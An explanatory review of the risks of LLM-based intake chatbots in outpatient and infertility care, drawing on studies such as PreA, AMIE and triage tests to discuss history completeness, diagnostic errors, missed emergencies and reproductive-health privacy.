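# Risks of AI Intake Chatbots in Outpatient Care: Workload, Clinician Trust and Reproductive-Health Privacy

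## What intake chatbots do in a clinic

An intake chatbot is a conversational AI system that takes a patient's medical history before a clinic visit and writes a pre-visit summary for the clinician. Some developers call it a pre-consultation agent. Current versions run on a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text that can hold a conversation and write summaries. The patient types or speaks the answers, at home or in the waiting room. Some chatbots also offer a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the patient's problem, usually ranked by likelihood, and some propose tests.

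Intake chatbots take over history-taking from the doctor. They ask patients what is wrong, when it began, and which illnesses, operations and medicines came before. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) built such a chatbot for infertility cases. *Evaluating the Feasibility and Accuracy of Large Language Models for Medical History-Taking*, their paper, cites older estimates that doctors reach 60–80% of diagnoses from the history alone, and counts history-taking among the slowest parts of an infertility work-up. Automating it could therefore save doctors time, but mistakes in the history can lead to a wrong diagnosis.

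### From booking to the clinical note

In an ordinary outpatient clinic, a patient books a visit and briefly gives a reason for it, which clinicians call the chief complaint. A nurse may check whether the case is urgent, the patient may fill in a form, and then the doctor takes the history in the consulting room. Some doctors know very little about the patient before then. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes two hospitals in western China where the routine report that specialists saw before a visit gave only the patient's age and sex.

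After a patient books an appointment, the clinic sends a link to the chatbot or a member of staff offers it in the waiting room, and the patient accepts or declines. The timing probably affects the answers. A patient at home a few days before the visit can look up the date of an operation or find an old laboratory report, while one in the waiting room has only a phone, their memory and perhaps a relative to help.

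In their October 2026 review, *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*, Sorin and Klang describe how an intake chatbot should question a patient. The chatbot first asks what is troubling the patient, without offering a menu of symptoms, and bases each following question on the patient's answers. If a patient reports tiredness, it asks what makes it hard to finish an ordinary activity. If the patient falls asleep, it asks about sleep. If the patient has to stop for breath, it asks when the breathlessness began and whether it also occurs at rest. Before asking about one symptom in detail, the chatbot asks what else is wrong and which concern matters most, because a patient may start with whatever is easiest to describe.

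Sorin and Klang propose that the LLM summarize the conversation when the questions end, and that the patient check the summary. In their example, a patient asks for a thyroid test, and further questions reveal several months of tiredness and three weeks of poor sleep since a change of shift. The first summary wrongly dates the tiredness from the shift change, but the patient corrects it, so the doctor gets the right timeline. Sorin and Klang also recommend marking unanswered questions as unanswered, and recording a symptom as absent only if the patient denied having it. Products on sale may do some of this or none.

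The clinician reads the summary before the consultation, confirms the main points with the patient, asks about whatever is missing and carries out the physical examination. Urgent symptoms need to reach a clinician sooner. If a patient who came about a rash mentions breathlessness that began that morning, Sorin and Klang would have the system alert a triage clinician before asking anything more about the rash. After the visit, the clinician writes the clinical note, the part of the medical record that later doctors will rely on. Whether any of the chatbot's text goes into that note depends on how the clinic has set up the system.

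### Questionnaires, conversations and the infertility history

Clinics collected patient histories by computer well before LLMs. *Evaluation of Prompt Design and Internal Reasoning in Chatbot-Based Medical History Taking* summarises earlier research, which found a persistent gap between what patients report and what doctors write down, and found that computerised history-taking gave better and more consistent data than doctors' records alone. A fixed questionnaire asks everyone the same questions, or follows branches that a programmer wrote in advance, so it can't follow up an answer the programmer did not foresee. An LLM composes each question from what the patient has just said, so it can rephrase a question or follow up an odd reply. But nobody knows beforehand exactly which questions a given patient will get, and the conversation can end without covering an item that a fixed form would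 always include.

An infertility consultation is a hard test of either method. Liu and colleagues gave their chatbot a template of 22 items for the history to cover:

| Group | Items |
|---|---|
| Basic information | Age; chief complaint; history of the present condition; past illnesses; medications; operations |
| Infertility history | Duration of infertility; number of past pregnancies; number of abortions; type of abortion; number of living children; type of delivery; menstrual cycle; length of periods |
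| Earlier tests and treatment | Male partner's semen analysis; anti-Müllerian hormone (a marker of the remaining egg supply); X-ray of the womb and fallopian tubes; hysteroscopy and laparoscopy (inspection of the womb and pelvis with a camera); examination of tissue after an abortion; flushing of the tubes; insemination; in vitro fertilisation (IVF) |

Many of these items depend on one another. For example, a patient who has never been pregnant needs no questions about deliveries or abortions, but a patient with two earlier pregnancies needs several. Doctors use "abortion" for both miscarriage and termination, so the chatbot needs to ask separately which type the patient had. Many patients will not remember a hormone value or what an X-ray showed. The semen analysis concerns another person, who may not be present or know about the chat. Some answers, especially about an earlier abortion,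 contain information that a patient may have kept from a partner or that other people could use against her.

Liu and colleagues used 70 real cases from West China Second University Hospital in Chengdu, but a second LLM played the patient, so no real patient had to decide what to disclose. The LLM was designed to answer accurately from the case file.

### What the clinician receives

The clinician may receive only a summary of the patient's history, a summary with suggested diagnoses and tests, or a complete draft of the clinical note, and which of these they receive matters a good deal for safety.

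A history summary contains only what the patient reported, in shorter form. If it lists one earlier pregnancy when there were two, the doctor can catch the error by asking the patient during the visit, but may not ask if the summary looks tidy.

If the document includes suggested diagnoses and tests, its errors can also affect the doctor's reasoning. Suppose the summary for an infertility patient names blocked fallopian tubes as the most likely cause and proposes an X-ray. A doctor who reads this before meeting the patient may give the first idea too much weight, which psychologists call anchoring. Or the doctor may follow a wrong suggestion that an independent check would have caught, which is called automation bias. Patients are little help in catching these errors because they can correct their own history but usually do not know their diagnosis.

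A complete draft note is written for the permanent record and becomes the doctor's own statement once signed. Some evidence on how clinicians handle such drafts comes from ambient scribes, tools that listen to a consultation and write it up. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians assessed 494 scribe notes and reported that 83.6% needed changes to less than a quarter of the text and 21.1% needed no editing before filing. That could reflect good drafts or light checking, and it is impossible to tell which from the clinicians' own reports. Doctors would also have less to check an intake chatbot's draft against, because they would not have heard the chat, whereas they attend the visits that scribes document.

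A chatbot's report written for one purpose can later be used for another. Tao and colleagues showed specialists the report on the patient's phone so that nobody could paste it into a clinical note. But they also suggest that hospitals could later use these reports to help doctors write their notes, because many doctors in the trial had left parts of theirs blank.

### PreA: a randomised trial in western China

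Most of what researchers know about intake chatbots with real patients comes from two very different studies. The larger, a trial by Tao and colleagues, tested PreA (short for "preassessment"), a chatbot that runs on a small OpenAI model of the GPT-4 generation. Patients, caregivers, community health workers, nurses, doctors and hospital administrators helped design it. To refine it, 120 patients and caregivers and 89 health workers from 11 provinces first tried to provoke harmful or biased answers. The developers then refined it further using simulated patients with low health literacy.

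PreA conducts the conversation in two stages. In the inquiry stage, it asks questions by voice or text, following standard guidelines for a general consultation. The developers aimed for 8–10 turns after feedback from local patients and staff. In the conclusion stage, it lists one to three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, to reduce anchoring. The specialist then receives a referral report with the patient's details, chief complaint, symptoms, medical and family history, preliminary diagnoses, suggested investigations, treatment recommendations and a short summary. At one item per turn, ten turns would leave more than half of the 22 infertility-history items unasked, so the chatbot would have to ask about several at once or rely on the patient to volunteer them.

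Between February and April 2025, research staff recruited people in the waiting rooms of the two hospitals. They randomly assigned 2,138 participants to use PreA alone, use it with help from a medical assistant, or not use it, and analysed 2,069 of them. The assisted group was included to test whether the chatbot worked without staff help. In 21.7% of cases the participant was a care partner rather than the patient, which is unremarkable in a general clinic but would raise questions in a fertility clinic. The 111 participating specialists came from 24 disciplines. The main outcomes were consultation length, specialists' ratings of how far the report helped them coordinate care, and patients' ratings of how easy communication was. Specialists did not know whether a chatbot user had received help, but patients knew which group they were in, which may have influenced their ratings.

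Random assignment is the trial's main strength, because it lets Tao and colleagues attribute differences between the groups to PreA. The comparison is weaker. Specialists in the control group had a report with only age and sex, so the trial can show whether a chatbot's report is more useful than almost no information, but not whether it is more useful than a nurse's history or a well-designed form. Sorin and Klang add that the reports combined histories with suggested diagnoses and tests, so the trial tested more than history-taking. The trial also has no separate result for fertility care, because the subgroup analyses sort patients into medical, surgical, mixed and paediatric disciplines.

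### AMIE: a supervised study in Boston

The other study, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), tested Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center from April to November 2025. The Lancet published it in October 2026, according to Google's announcement, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026).

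AMIE runs on Google's Gemini 2.5 models with no additional medical training. Throughout a chat it maintains a working file that holds a summary of the patient so far, the current differential diagnosis, the gaps in the information and a draft management plan. It chooses its questions to fill those gaps. The conversation has five phases:

1. Intake, in which AMIE asks for basic details and the chief complaint.
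2. History-taking, with questions that depend on the diagnoses under consideration.
3. Diagnostic validation, in which it tries to tell the competing diagnoses apart, then repeats its understanding to the patient and invites corrections.
4. Assessment, in which it presents possible diagnoses or next steps, with disclaimers, as matters to discuss with the clinician.
5. Wrap-up, in which the patient can go on asking questions.

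AMIE therefore gave the patient its list of possible diagnoses before any doctor had seen the case. The clinician later received the full transcript and a summary, including that list. If the visit was with a resident, a doctor still in training, these went to the resident and not to the supervising physician. The researchers withheld AMIE's management plan from both clinician and patient and kept it for their own comparisons. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) note in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* that AMIE had no access to the patient's medical record.

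Every participant in the study used AMIE. Without a comparison group, the study can show that the arrangement is workable but not that it is better than usual care. Staff looked for patients with an upcoming urgent care visit who had one complaint and did not need emergency treatment. These patients chatted by text on a computer, not a phone, up to five days before the visit. A physician watched every chat through screen sharing on a video call. The physician was to step in if there was an immediate risk of harm to the patient or others, if the chat caused serious distress, if it could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. Afterwards the same physician talked to the patient and corrected any errors. One hundred patients completed the chat, and 98 of them went on to their appointment.

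Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam compare this oversight to a trainee seeing patients under a senior doctor's supervision. The comparison is fair for the study, but a clinic that bought such a system would be unlikely to assign a physician to watch each conversation. Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of the UK's Royal College of GPs, objects in Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* that the study cannot show how safe the approach would be without that supervision.

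The selection of patients also limits how far the study applies to reproductive medicine. Participants had to have English as their primary language and use the clinic's online portal. Brodeur and colleagues excluded mental health complaints and, because of hospital ethics board constraints, anyone with a known pregnancy. Even so, 2 of the 114 people who started the study chat had to leave it when a concern about pregnancy or mental health came up. In both cases, the clinic had a different reason for the visit on file. Only one of these cases involved pregnancy, but it shows that a chatbot can unexpectedly collect reproductive-health information before a visit booked for another reason.

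### Use in late 2026

No country appears to publish a count of clinics that use intake chatbots. The best evidence of routine use comes from China, where large public hospitals in richer regions have introduced them, in Shanghai as early as 2021. In April 2025, Li, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 394 adults who had visited a tertiary hospital, the top tier of the Chinese system, within the previous two weeks (*Use of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Conversational Agents to Improve Patient Experience*, 2025). During the visit, 209 (53%) said they had used a conversational agent, including 11 of the 33 respondents in obstetrics and gynaecology.

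The survey is decent evidence that pre-visit chatbots are common in big Chinese hospitals, but poor evidence for a national rate, because the respondents belonged to an online survey panel, nearly half were aged 18 to 25, and four in five lived in cities. Some of the tools in the survey may also be older question-and-answer programs without an LLM, since the Shanghai systems of 2021 predate ChatGPT.

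In the United States, it is easier to find intake chatbot products than clinics that use them. Epic, a major supplier of electronic health records, splits the task between two assistants, Emmie and Art. According to Epic's own description, reproduced by The Health Care Blog (2025), Emmie holds open-ended conversations with patients about their health, and Art uses Emmie's data to prepare summaries for the doctor before the visit. Together they amount to an intake chatbot, but clinics may so far have switched on only narrower functions. Becker's Hospital Review's *What Epic is signaling for 2026* lists insurance details, medication review and document signing among the pre-visit tasks planned for Emmie. HIT Consultant names Sutter Health as the first health system to go live with the conversational version. The Miami Herald also names Reid Health, where Epic presents Emmie as a way to help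 patients understand and manage their care. HIT Consultant also reports Epic's announcement that more than 85% of its customers use its AI, but that figure covers all of the company's AI functions, so it doesn't measure the use of intake chatbots.

Smaller firms sell tools for single specialties. AllaiHealth, an Atlanta company, conducts AI interviews before visits for bone, joint and muscle problems, according to *Advancing Musculoskeletal Care Using AI and Digital Health Applications*, a review of commercial products. Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *AI is coming for primary care*, reports that Oura, which makes health-tracking rings, announced plans in November 2026 to buy Counsel Health, an AI-based primary care company. In Britain, Tzortziou Brown described such tools as still to come in the National Health Service and asked for larger, independent studies first.

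## What the chatbot records, misses and gets wrong

Errors can enter a pre-visit summary at several points. A chatbot may fail to ask about an operation, record the wrong year for it, or record the whole history correctly but suggest the wrong diagnosis. Liu and colleagues scored these steps separately in their infertility study, which makes it easier to see where errors occur.

### The infertility test

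The LLM that questioned the simulated patient had instructions to act as an infertility expert and to work towards a diagnosis, not just collect information. At the end it wrote a medical record, a differential diagnosis and a judgement of the type of infertility. The researchers tried two OpenAI models in this role, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. They ran all 70 cases three times with each model, producing 210 histories per model and 420 in total.

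Completeness was the share of the 22 required items that the chatbot covered:

$$\text{Completeness} = \frac{\text{items covered}}{\text{items required}} \times 100\%$$

A chatbot can cover every item and still write the answers down wrongly, so the researchers also calculated an F1 score, which compares the chatbot's record with the original case file fact by fact. Precision is the share of facts in the chatbot's record that are correct. Recall is the share of facts in the case file that the record captured. F1 combines the two, and is low if either of them is low:

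$$F_1 = 2 \times \frac{\text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

In a hypothetical example, a patient's case file holds ten facts, and the clinic requires a question about each. She is 34, has been trying to conceive for two years, and has had one pregnancy, which ended in a miscarriage. She has no children, a 28-day cycle and five-day periods. She has had her appendix out, takes no medicines, and has an anti-Müllerian hormone level of 1.9 ng/mL. Her partner's semen analysis was normal.

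The chatbot asks about everything except the hormone level, so completeness is 9/10 (90%). When asked about earlier pregnancies, the patient answers "none that lasted", but the chatbot writes "no earlier pregnancies". The record holds nine facts, eight of them correct. Precision is 8/9 (0.89), recall is 8/10 (0.80), and F1 is 0.84.

The two models scored as follows:

| Measure | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
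|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 77.11% | 97.58% |
| F1 score | 0.9029 | 0.9258 |
| Differential diagnosis (1 = irrelevant, 3 = fully matches the case) | 2.0524 | 2.0048 |
| Infertility type correct | 0.5905 | 0.6476 |

GPT-4o covered about 17 of the 22 items on average, and GPT-4o-mini covered between 21 and 22. The difference in F1 was small and only just statistically significant (p = 0.045), and the differences in the last two rows were not significant.

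GPT-4o skipped five items and still scored above 0.90 on F1, probably because recall counts only facts that are in the case file. If a patient never had a hysteroscopy and her file doesn't mention one, the chatbot's score doesn't drop when it fails to ask. In a real clinic there is no case file to check against, so the doctor can't tell whether an unasked question would have turned up something important.

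### How a good record leads to the wrong type

Both models recorded the history well but often misidentified the type of infertility. GPT-4o got it right in 124 of 210 histories (59%) and GPT-4o-mini in 136 (65%). Liu and colleagues do not list the types they used, but doctors usually distinguish primary infertility, in which the patient has never been pregnant, from secondary infertility, in which she has. If these were the two categories, random guessing would have been right about half the time.

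Suppose the chatbot had also asked the invented patient about her hormone level and recorded it correctly. Completeness would be 100% and F1 would be 0.90, about the same as GPT-4o's average. But the record would still show no previous pregnancy, so her secondary infertility would look like primary infertility. F1 gives every fact the same weight, so the length of her periods counts as much as the miscarriage.

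A model can also draw the wrong conclusion from correct facts, for example by not counting a miscarriage as a pregnancy. Liu and colleagues attribute such errors to overlap between some subtypes, especially when a couple's infertility has several causes.

GPT-4o-mini's judgements also changed from one run to the next. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely repeated results agree, was 0.562 for its classification of infertility type. Perfect agreement would be 1, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. With three runs per case, 0.562 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.3 between runs, so the same patient giving the same answers could easily be classified differently on a second attempt. Liu and colleagues read GPT-4o-mini's smaller spread of scores as a sign of reliability, but this is doubtful. If each case's score is an average of right and wrong answers over three runs,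 disagreement between runs pulls the scores towards the middle and makes the spread smaller.

### A patient who never forgets

The simulated patient probably made both models look better than they would in a clinic. It spoke like someone without medical training, but it answered accurately and said so when the file lacked a detail. Real patients misdate operations, mix up two hormone tests and guess at their partner's results. A woman may leave out a very early miscarriage because nobody told her it counted as a pregnancy. Some patients also deliberately withhold information.

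Developers can build some of this into a simulation. *VeriSim* (2026), a framework for testing medical AI, gives its simulated patients faults adjustable from 0 to 4. At level 0 for memory, the patient remembers everything with exact dates and times, while at level 2 the patient often forgets details and says things like "maybe a few weeks ago". Liu and colleagues' patient was close to level 0, so their F1 scores measure how well the chatbot recorded correct answers. A summary can match what a patient said and still be wrong about what happened to her.

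The same gap may appear in the AMIE study, where real patients rated the conversations lower than actors had in earlier simulations. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the limits of simulated consultations. Ratings do not measure accuracy, but the difference is a reason not to assume that a chatbot that interviews well in simulations will do as well in the clinic.

### What newer models have improved

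OpenAI released GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in 2024, and both are now several generations old. Nobody appears to have repeated the infertility interviews with a current model, but related studies suggest the results would be better.

Balloli, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *PATHFinder Agent for Tailored Prenatal Care*, compared older and newer models in their system, which interviews a pregnant patient and drafts a care plan. They tested it on invented patients and scored the plans against expert-written criteria, such as the right number of visits and timing of ultrasound scans. GPT-4o scored 57.25% on average, and GPT-5.2, which is also no longer new, scored 77.6%. The models did best on visit frequency and worst on recommending tests and other services.

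The infertility-type problem also looks solvable. In *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) trained models on more than 8,000 infertility treatment records from the same Chengdu hospital. Their two best versions both identified the type of infertility correctly in 92.57% of cases. But these models worked from finished hospital records without interviewing anyone, so the result shows only that an LLM can learn the classification when the facts are already recorded.

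The same models did worse on harder decisions. They chose the treatment doctors had recorded in about 74–76% of cases. Their initial diagnosis matched the doctors' exactly in 16–20% of cases and at least partly in 87–89%. When physicians reviewed 100 cases without knowing who had written which answer, they found a hallucination rate (invented or unsupported content) of 18.6% for one version and 15.0% for the other. The physicians preferred the version with more hallucinations because they found its reasoning clearer and its treatment plans more feasible.

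Clear reasoning is therefore weak evidence that a summary is right. Another study by this group, *Reliability of Large Language Model Generated Clinical Reasoning in Assisted Reproductive Technology* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025), looked at the reasoning itself. The researchers gave DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, 200 real cases with the doctors' diagnosis and treatment plan, and asked it to explain step by step how the one led to the other. The instructions included either no worked examples, five randomly chosen examples with brief reasoning, or six examples that doctors had picked to cover different treatments and written out in full. Reproductive physicians with over ten years' experience then scored the explanations from 1 to 5, without knowing which instructions had produced them.

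| Instructions | Logic and clarity | Use of the patient's information | Clinical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 4.18 | 4.30 | 3.85 |
| Random, brief examples | 4.31 | 4.42 | 3.91 |
| Selected, detailed examples | 4.56 | 4.66 | 4.18 |

Clinical accuracy was the lowest score in every row, and random examples did not improve it significantly. In one case, a couple who both carried a harmful gene variant had ended a pregnancy because the fetus was affected, and had used contraception since. They needed genetic testing of embryos, and the doctors had chosen to inject a single sperm into each egg because other sperm could contaminate the test. With no examples or random ones, the model wrote that ordinary IVF would do because the man's semen was normal. It also did not mention that the couple had no infertility diagnosis. The model made these mistakes even though its input included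 the doctors' correct plan, which an intake chatbot would not have.

The researchers also had GPT-4o score the same explanations. It gave all three sets between 3.96 and 4.00 on every measure, so its scores did not reflect the differences that the physicians saw. This is a problem for any study that uses an LLM as the judge, including the one by Balloli and colleagues. Their percentages are best read as a rough ranking of models.

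### How instructions change what the chatbot asks

The developer's instructions affect the interview as well as the reasoning. *Evaluation of Prompt Design and Internal Reasoning in Chatbot-Based Medical History Taking*, published in August 2026, tested this with Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters that the researchers ran on a laptop. Six people without medical training acted out 66 primary care cases, two for each of 33 symptoms. Each case had a checklist of the history items a doctor would need, and three physicians marked which ones the chatbot asked about.

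The researchers tested the model with minimal and detailed instructions, and with its reasoning mode on and off. The detailed instructions set out an order of topics and told the model to consider several diagnoses. In reasoning mode, the model works through intermediate steps before each question. For comparison, the actors also used Ubie, a commercial symptom checker with fixed multiple-choice questions. The table gives the share of checklist items covered.

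| Set-up | All items | Past illnesses | Family history | Social history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions, reasoning on | 72.3% | 93.0% | 98.2% | 45.3% |
| Minimal instructions, reasoning on | 60.5% | 53.5% | 58.9% | 19.3% |
| Detailed instructions, reasoning off | 59.8% | 36.0% | 7.1% | 12.0% |
| Minimal instructions, reasoning off | 54.0% | 45.6% | 21.4% | 21.1% |
| Multiple-choice symptom checker | 51.1% | 94.7% | 3.6% | 11.4% |

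Even the best set-up missed more than a quarter of the items. Without either aid, the LLM did about as well as the multiple-choice program. Detailed instructions alone helped little with past illnesses and family history, apparently because the model stayed on the current symptom and never reached the later topics. The researchers stopped every LLM conversation after 15 turns but did not tell the model about the limit, so it could not leave time for those topics. Social history scores were low because the detailed instructions asked only about smoking and alcohol, while the checklists covered more.

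This pattern would be worse for an infertility clinic than for most others, because most of the 22 items in Liu and colleagues' template concern the past, including earlier pregnancies, operations and tests. A chatbot that asks mostly about the patient's present complaint could write a fluent summary and leave out most of what the specialist needs. Larger models may do better, but a clinic can't tell just from knowing which model a chatbot uses, because the same model covered between 54% and 72% of the items depending on how the researchers set it up.

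### Suggested diagnoses and unnecessary tests

The best evidence on chatbot-suggested diagnoses for real patients comes from Brodeur and colleagues' study of AMIE. Eight weeks after each visit, three internists who had not seen AMIE's output read the patient's chart and settled on a final diagnosis. That diagnosis, or one very close to it, was among AMIE's first seven suggestions in 88 of 98 cases (90%), among the first three in 73 (75%) and ranked first in 55 (56%).

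AMIE's suggested diagnoses are good as a list of possibilities to consider, but a doctor who simply accepted the top suggestion would have been wrong in 44% of cases. AMIE's confidence would not have helped the doctor choose, because it rose during the conversation whether or not the diagnosis was right. Printing a percentage beside each suggestion could therefore mislead doctors.

The study's method of establishing the final diagnosis also has a weakness. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed the diagnosis, and the chart held only the judgement of a clinician who may already have read AMIE's list. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher in these cases, but it was still high in the 46 cases with a confirming test, so this weakness can't explain most of the result.

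Physicians who did not know the source of each management plan found no significant difference between AMIE's plans and the clinicians' in appropriateness or safety, but they rated the clinicians' plans higher for practicality (p = 0.003) and cost-effectiveness (p = 0.004). The clinicians had the advantage of being able to examine the patient, read the medical record and consult AMIE's transcript. Brodeur and colleagues think AMIE rightly considered more diagnoses because it had less information, and that this led to a less economical work-up. An infertility chatbot that does not know a patient had an X-ray of her fallopian tubes last year may likewise propose another.

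Other chatbots have recommended unnecessary tests far more often than doctors. *Quality safety and disparity of an AI chatbot in managing chronic diseases* (Si, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tested ERNIE Bot, a free Chinese chatbot from Baidu, between December 2023 and April 2024. In 384 consultations, two trained actors posed as patients with either unstable angina or asthma and gave scripted answers. ERNIE Bot asked only 14.5% of the questions on the standard checklist. It made the right diagnosis in 77.3% of consultations and prescribed a correct drug in 94.3%, but it also recommended at least one unnecessary test in 91.9% and prescribed an inappropriate drug in 57.8%.

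The researchers then ran 40 consultations each with Chinese primary care doctors and two other models:

| | Correct diagnosis | Unnecessary tests | Inappropriate drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care doctors | 25.0% | 35.0% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 92.5% | 67.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 100% | 100% | 60.0% |

Good judgement only partly explains the doctors' low rate of unnecessary tests, because they also missed three diagnoses out of four. Still, the newer models were better than ERNIE Bot at diagnosis but no better at avoiding unnecessary tests. It is unclear how far this applies to fertility care, since these general chatbots acted as the patient's only doctor, whereas an intake chatbot's suggestions go to a clinician who can ignore them. Following a suggestion for an unnecessary test may have serious consequences in infertility care, though, where tests include surgery to look inside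 the pelvis.

Si and colleagues also varied the actors' stated circumstances at random. For the same illness, ERNIE Bot requested slightly more tests for richer patients (3.26 on average, against 2.93 for poorer ones) and prescribed them more drugs. A chatbot that asks how a patient will pay for IVF could receive a similar cue about the patient's wealth.

### Emergencies that intake must catch

Some of what a patient tells the chatbot needs attention before the appointment. In an ectopic pregnancy, the embryo grows outside the womb, usually in a fallopian tube, which can burst and bleed dangerously. Damaged tubes and IVF raise the risk. The first signs may be light bleeding and pain on one side, which a patient can mistake for a period. Ovarian hyperstimulation is an excessive reaction to fertility drugs that makes fluid leak into the abdomen and, in severe cases, around the lungs. It can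 start with bloating and nausea. A patient may also mention thoughts of self-harm, or violence by the partner she is trying to have a child with.

Liu and colleagues' template has no specific item for any of these. Pain or bleeding might come up in the history of the present condition, but a chatbot could score 100% for completeness without asking whether the patient is safe. Chatbots also handle vague symptoms poorly. In the Qwen3 simulation, coverage was lowest for nausea and vomiting, at 46% across all set-ups.

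In the AMIE study, the supervising physicians did not have to stop any of the 100 completed chats, but they made remarks to patients on three occasions. Brodeur and colleagues report that one supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient did not have. Another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. A third corrected AMIE, which had given a past operation a future date.

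Supervisors stopped none of the 100 chats, which is encouraging but limited statistical evidence. If the true rate of stops were 3%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none. Staff had also screened out emergencies, known pregnancies and mental health complaints, so the patients were at much lower risk than those of a fertility clinic. AMIE never had to send anyone to an emergency department, and Brodeur and colleagues say that its ability to do so with real patients has not been studied. Two of the three remarks concerned possible emergencies, which suggests that the supervisors added some safety even without stopping a chat.

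That supervision would be hard to provide on a large scale. Seven board-certified physicians shared the 100 chats, each supervising one patient at a time. The clinic had 1,452 urgent care visits during the study. Assuming 20 minutes for each chat and the physician's talk with the patient afterwards, supervising a chat for every visit would have taken about 480 hours of physicians' time. Physicians could instead review messages shortly after the chatbot sends them, which lets one doctor cover several patients. The French company Alan has a physician rate each of its chatbot's replies within 15 minutes, according to Brodeur and colleagues. But someone still has to be on duty whenever patients can use the chatbot, including at night.

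#### How often chatbots miss emergencies

The main danger of an unsupervised chatbot is under-triage, which means recommending less urgent care than the patient needs. The best-known figure comes from *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), which tested the chatbot OpenAI launched for consumers in January 2026 on 60 written cases, each in 16 variations. In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%), ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours instead of going to the emergency department.

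Those 64 responses came from only four cases, each describing either a worsening asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In an additional test on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, ChatGPT Health made no such errors in 128 responses.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) dispute the 52% figure in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. The original test made the model choose one of four letters and forbade it to ask questions. Fraile Navarro's team gave the same four cases to six newer general models, but not to ChatGPT Health. Under-triage was 17% with the original format, 50% when the models answered in their own words, and 21% when the patient's message sounded natural but the models still had to answer with a letter. In every free-text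 answer counted as a missed emergency, the model recommended getting care the same day, which the scoring treated as not urgent enough. In 60% of the free-text answers, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on something the model asked the patient to check or report.

Neither 52% nor 17% is a usable estimate for an intake chatbot, because an intake chatbot can ask the patient questions. The pattern of errors is more informative. ChatGPT Health recognised textbook emergencies but missed those in which the danger lay in how the illness was developing. An early ectopic pregnancy, with mild pain and a little bleeding, is more like the cases it missed. A patient with an appointment in three days may also readily believe that her symptoms can wait. In borderline cases, the recommended urgency changed more often when family or friends had played the symptoms down (13.3% against 3.3%), so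 a partner who calls it period pain could also affect the advice.

The results on self-harm are more worrying, and the dispute over letters and free text does not apply to them. Ramaswamy and colleagues described a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. When the message contained only his symptoms and history, ChatGPT Health showed a banner with a crisis line in all 16 responses. When the researchers added normal test results, it showed the banner in none. Across 14 such cases, the banner appeared in only four, and it appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought of a method than for those who had. The banner disappeared when the message included normal test results, and fertility patients often have pages of normal hormone results to report.

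Evidence from real clinics is thinner. Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, searched for studies up to November 2025 in which real primary care patients used AI triage tools. They found four studies, with under-triage rates between 2% and 17.2%. All four tools followed fixed rules or decision trees, and no study of a generative AI system met the review's criteria. None of the studies measured harm to patients directly. Tests of LLMs on written cases still give better results for clear emergencies. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models chose the right urgency 89.11% of the time, but half of the 50 cases were emergencies, far more than a clinic would see.

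#### Fixed questions for urgent problems

Rather than leave these questions to the LLM, a clinic can start with a few fixed ones, such as whether the patient might be pregnant, has pain or bleeding, or has recently taken drugs to stimulate her ovaries. Certain answers would automatically alert a nurse or doctor. The multiple-choice program in the Qwen3 simulation had the lowest coverage overall, but it asked about past illnesses almost every time because its questions were fixed. The prenatal system of Balloli and colleagues combines the two methods, with a standard form first and a conversation afterwards.

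Partner violence needs a different approach, and none of these studies reports how well a chatbot handles it. A chatbot cannot detect whether someone else is holding the phone or reading over the patient's shoulder, and a direct question or an offer of help could put her in danger if her partner sees it. It is probably safer for a clinician to ask when the patient is alone. If she raises the subject herself, the chatbot should alert trained staff without putting the details in a summary that her partner may read.

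### Letting the patient check the summary

One inexpensive remedy, proposed by Sorin and Klang, is to show the patient the summary before the clinician gets it. In the prenatal system, the patient reviews a draft report and can clarify it. But Balloli and colleagues have tested it only on invented patients, and none of the studies discussed here measured how many errors patients find. AMIE summarized its understanding for each patient and asked for corrections, but a supervisor still had to correct the date of the operation.

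Asking patients to check the record should work well for plain facts that they know. The invented patient would probably notice "no earlier pregnancies" and correct it. All nine recorded facts would then be right, F1 would rise from 0.84 to 0.95, and the doctor would see that she has secondary infertility.

She would be less likely to notice that her hormone level was missing, because people tend to check what is on the page. This is a good reason to list unasked and unanswered questions in the summary. Checking would not help if she had misremembered the date of her miscarriage, since she would confirm her own mistake. A patient who wanted to hide an earlier abortion could approve a summary that left it out. She also could not be expected to know whether a suggested diagnosis was plausible or a proposed test necessary.

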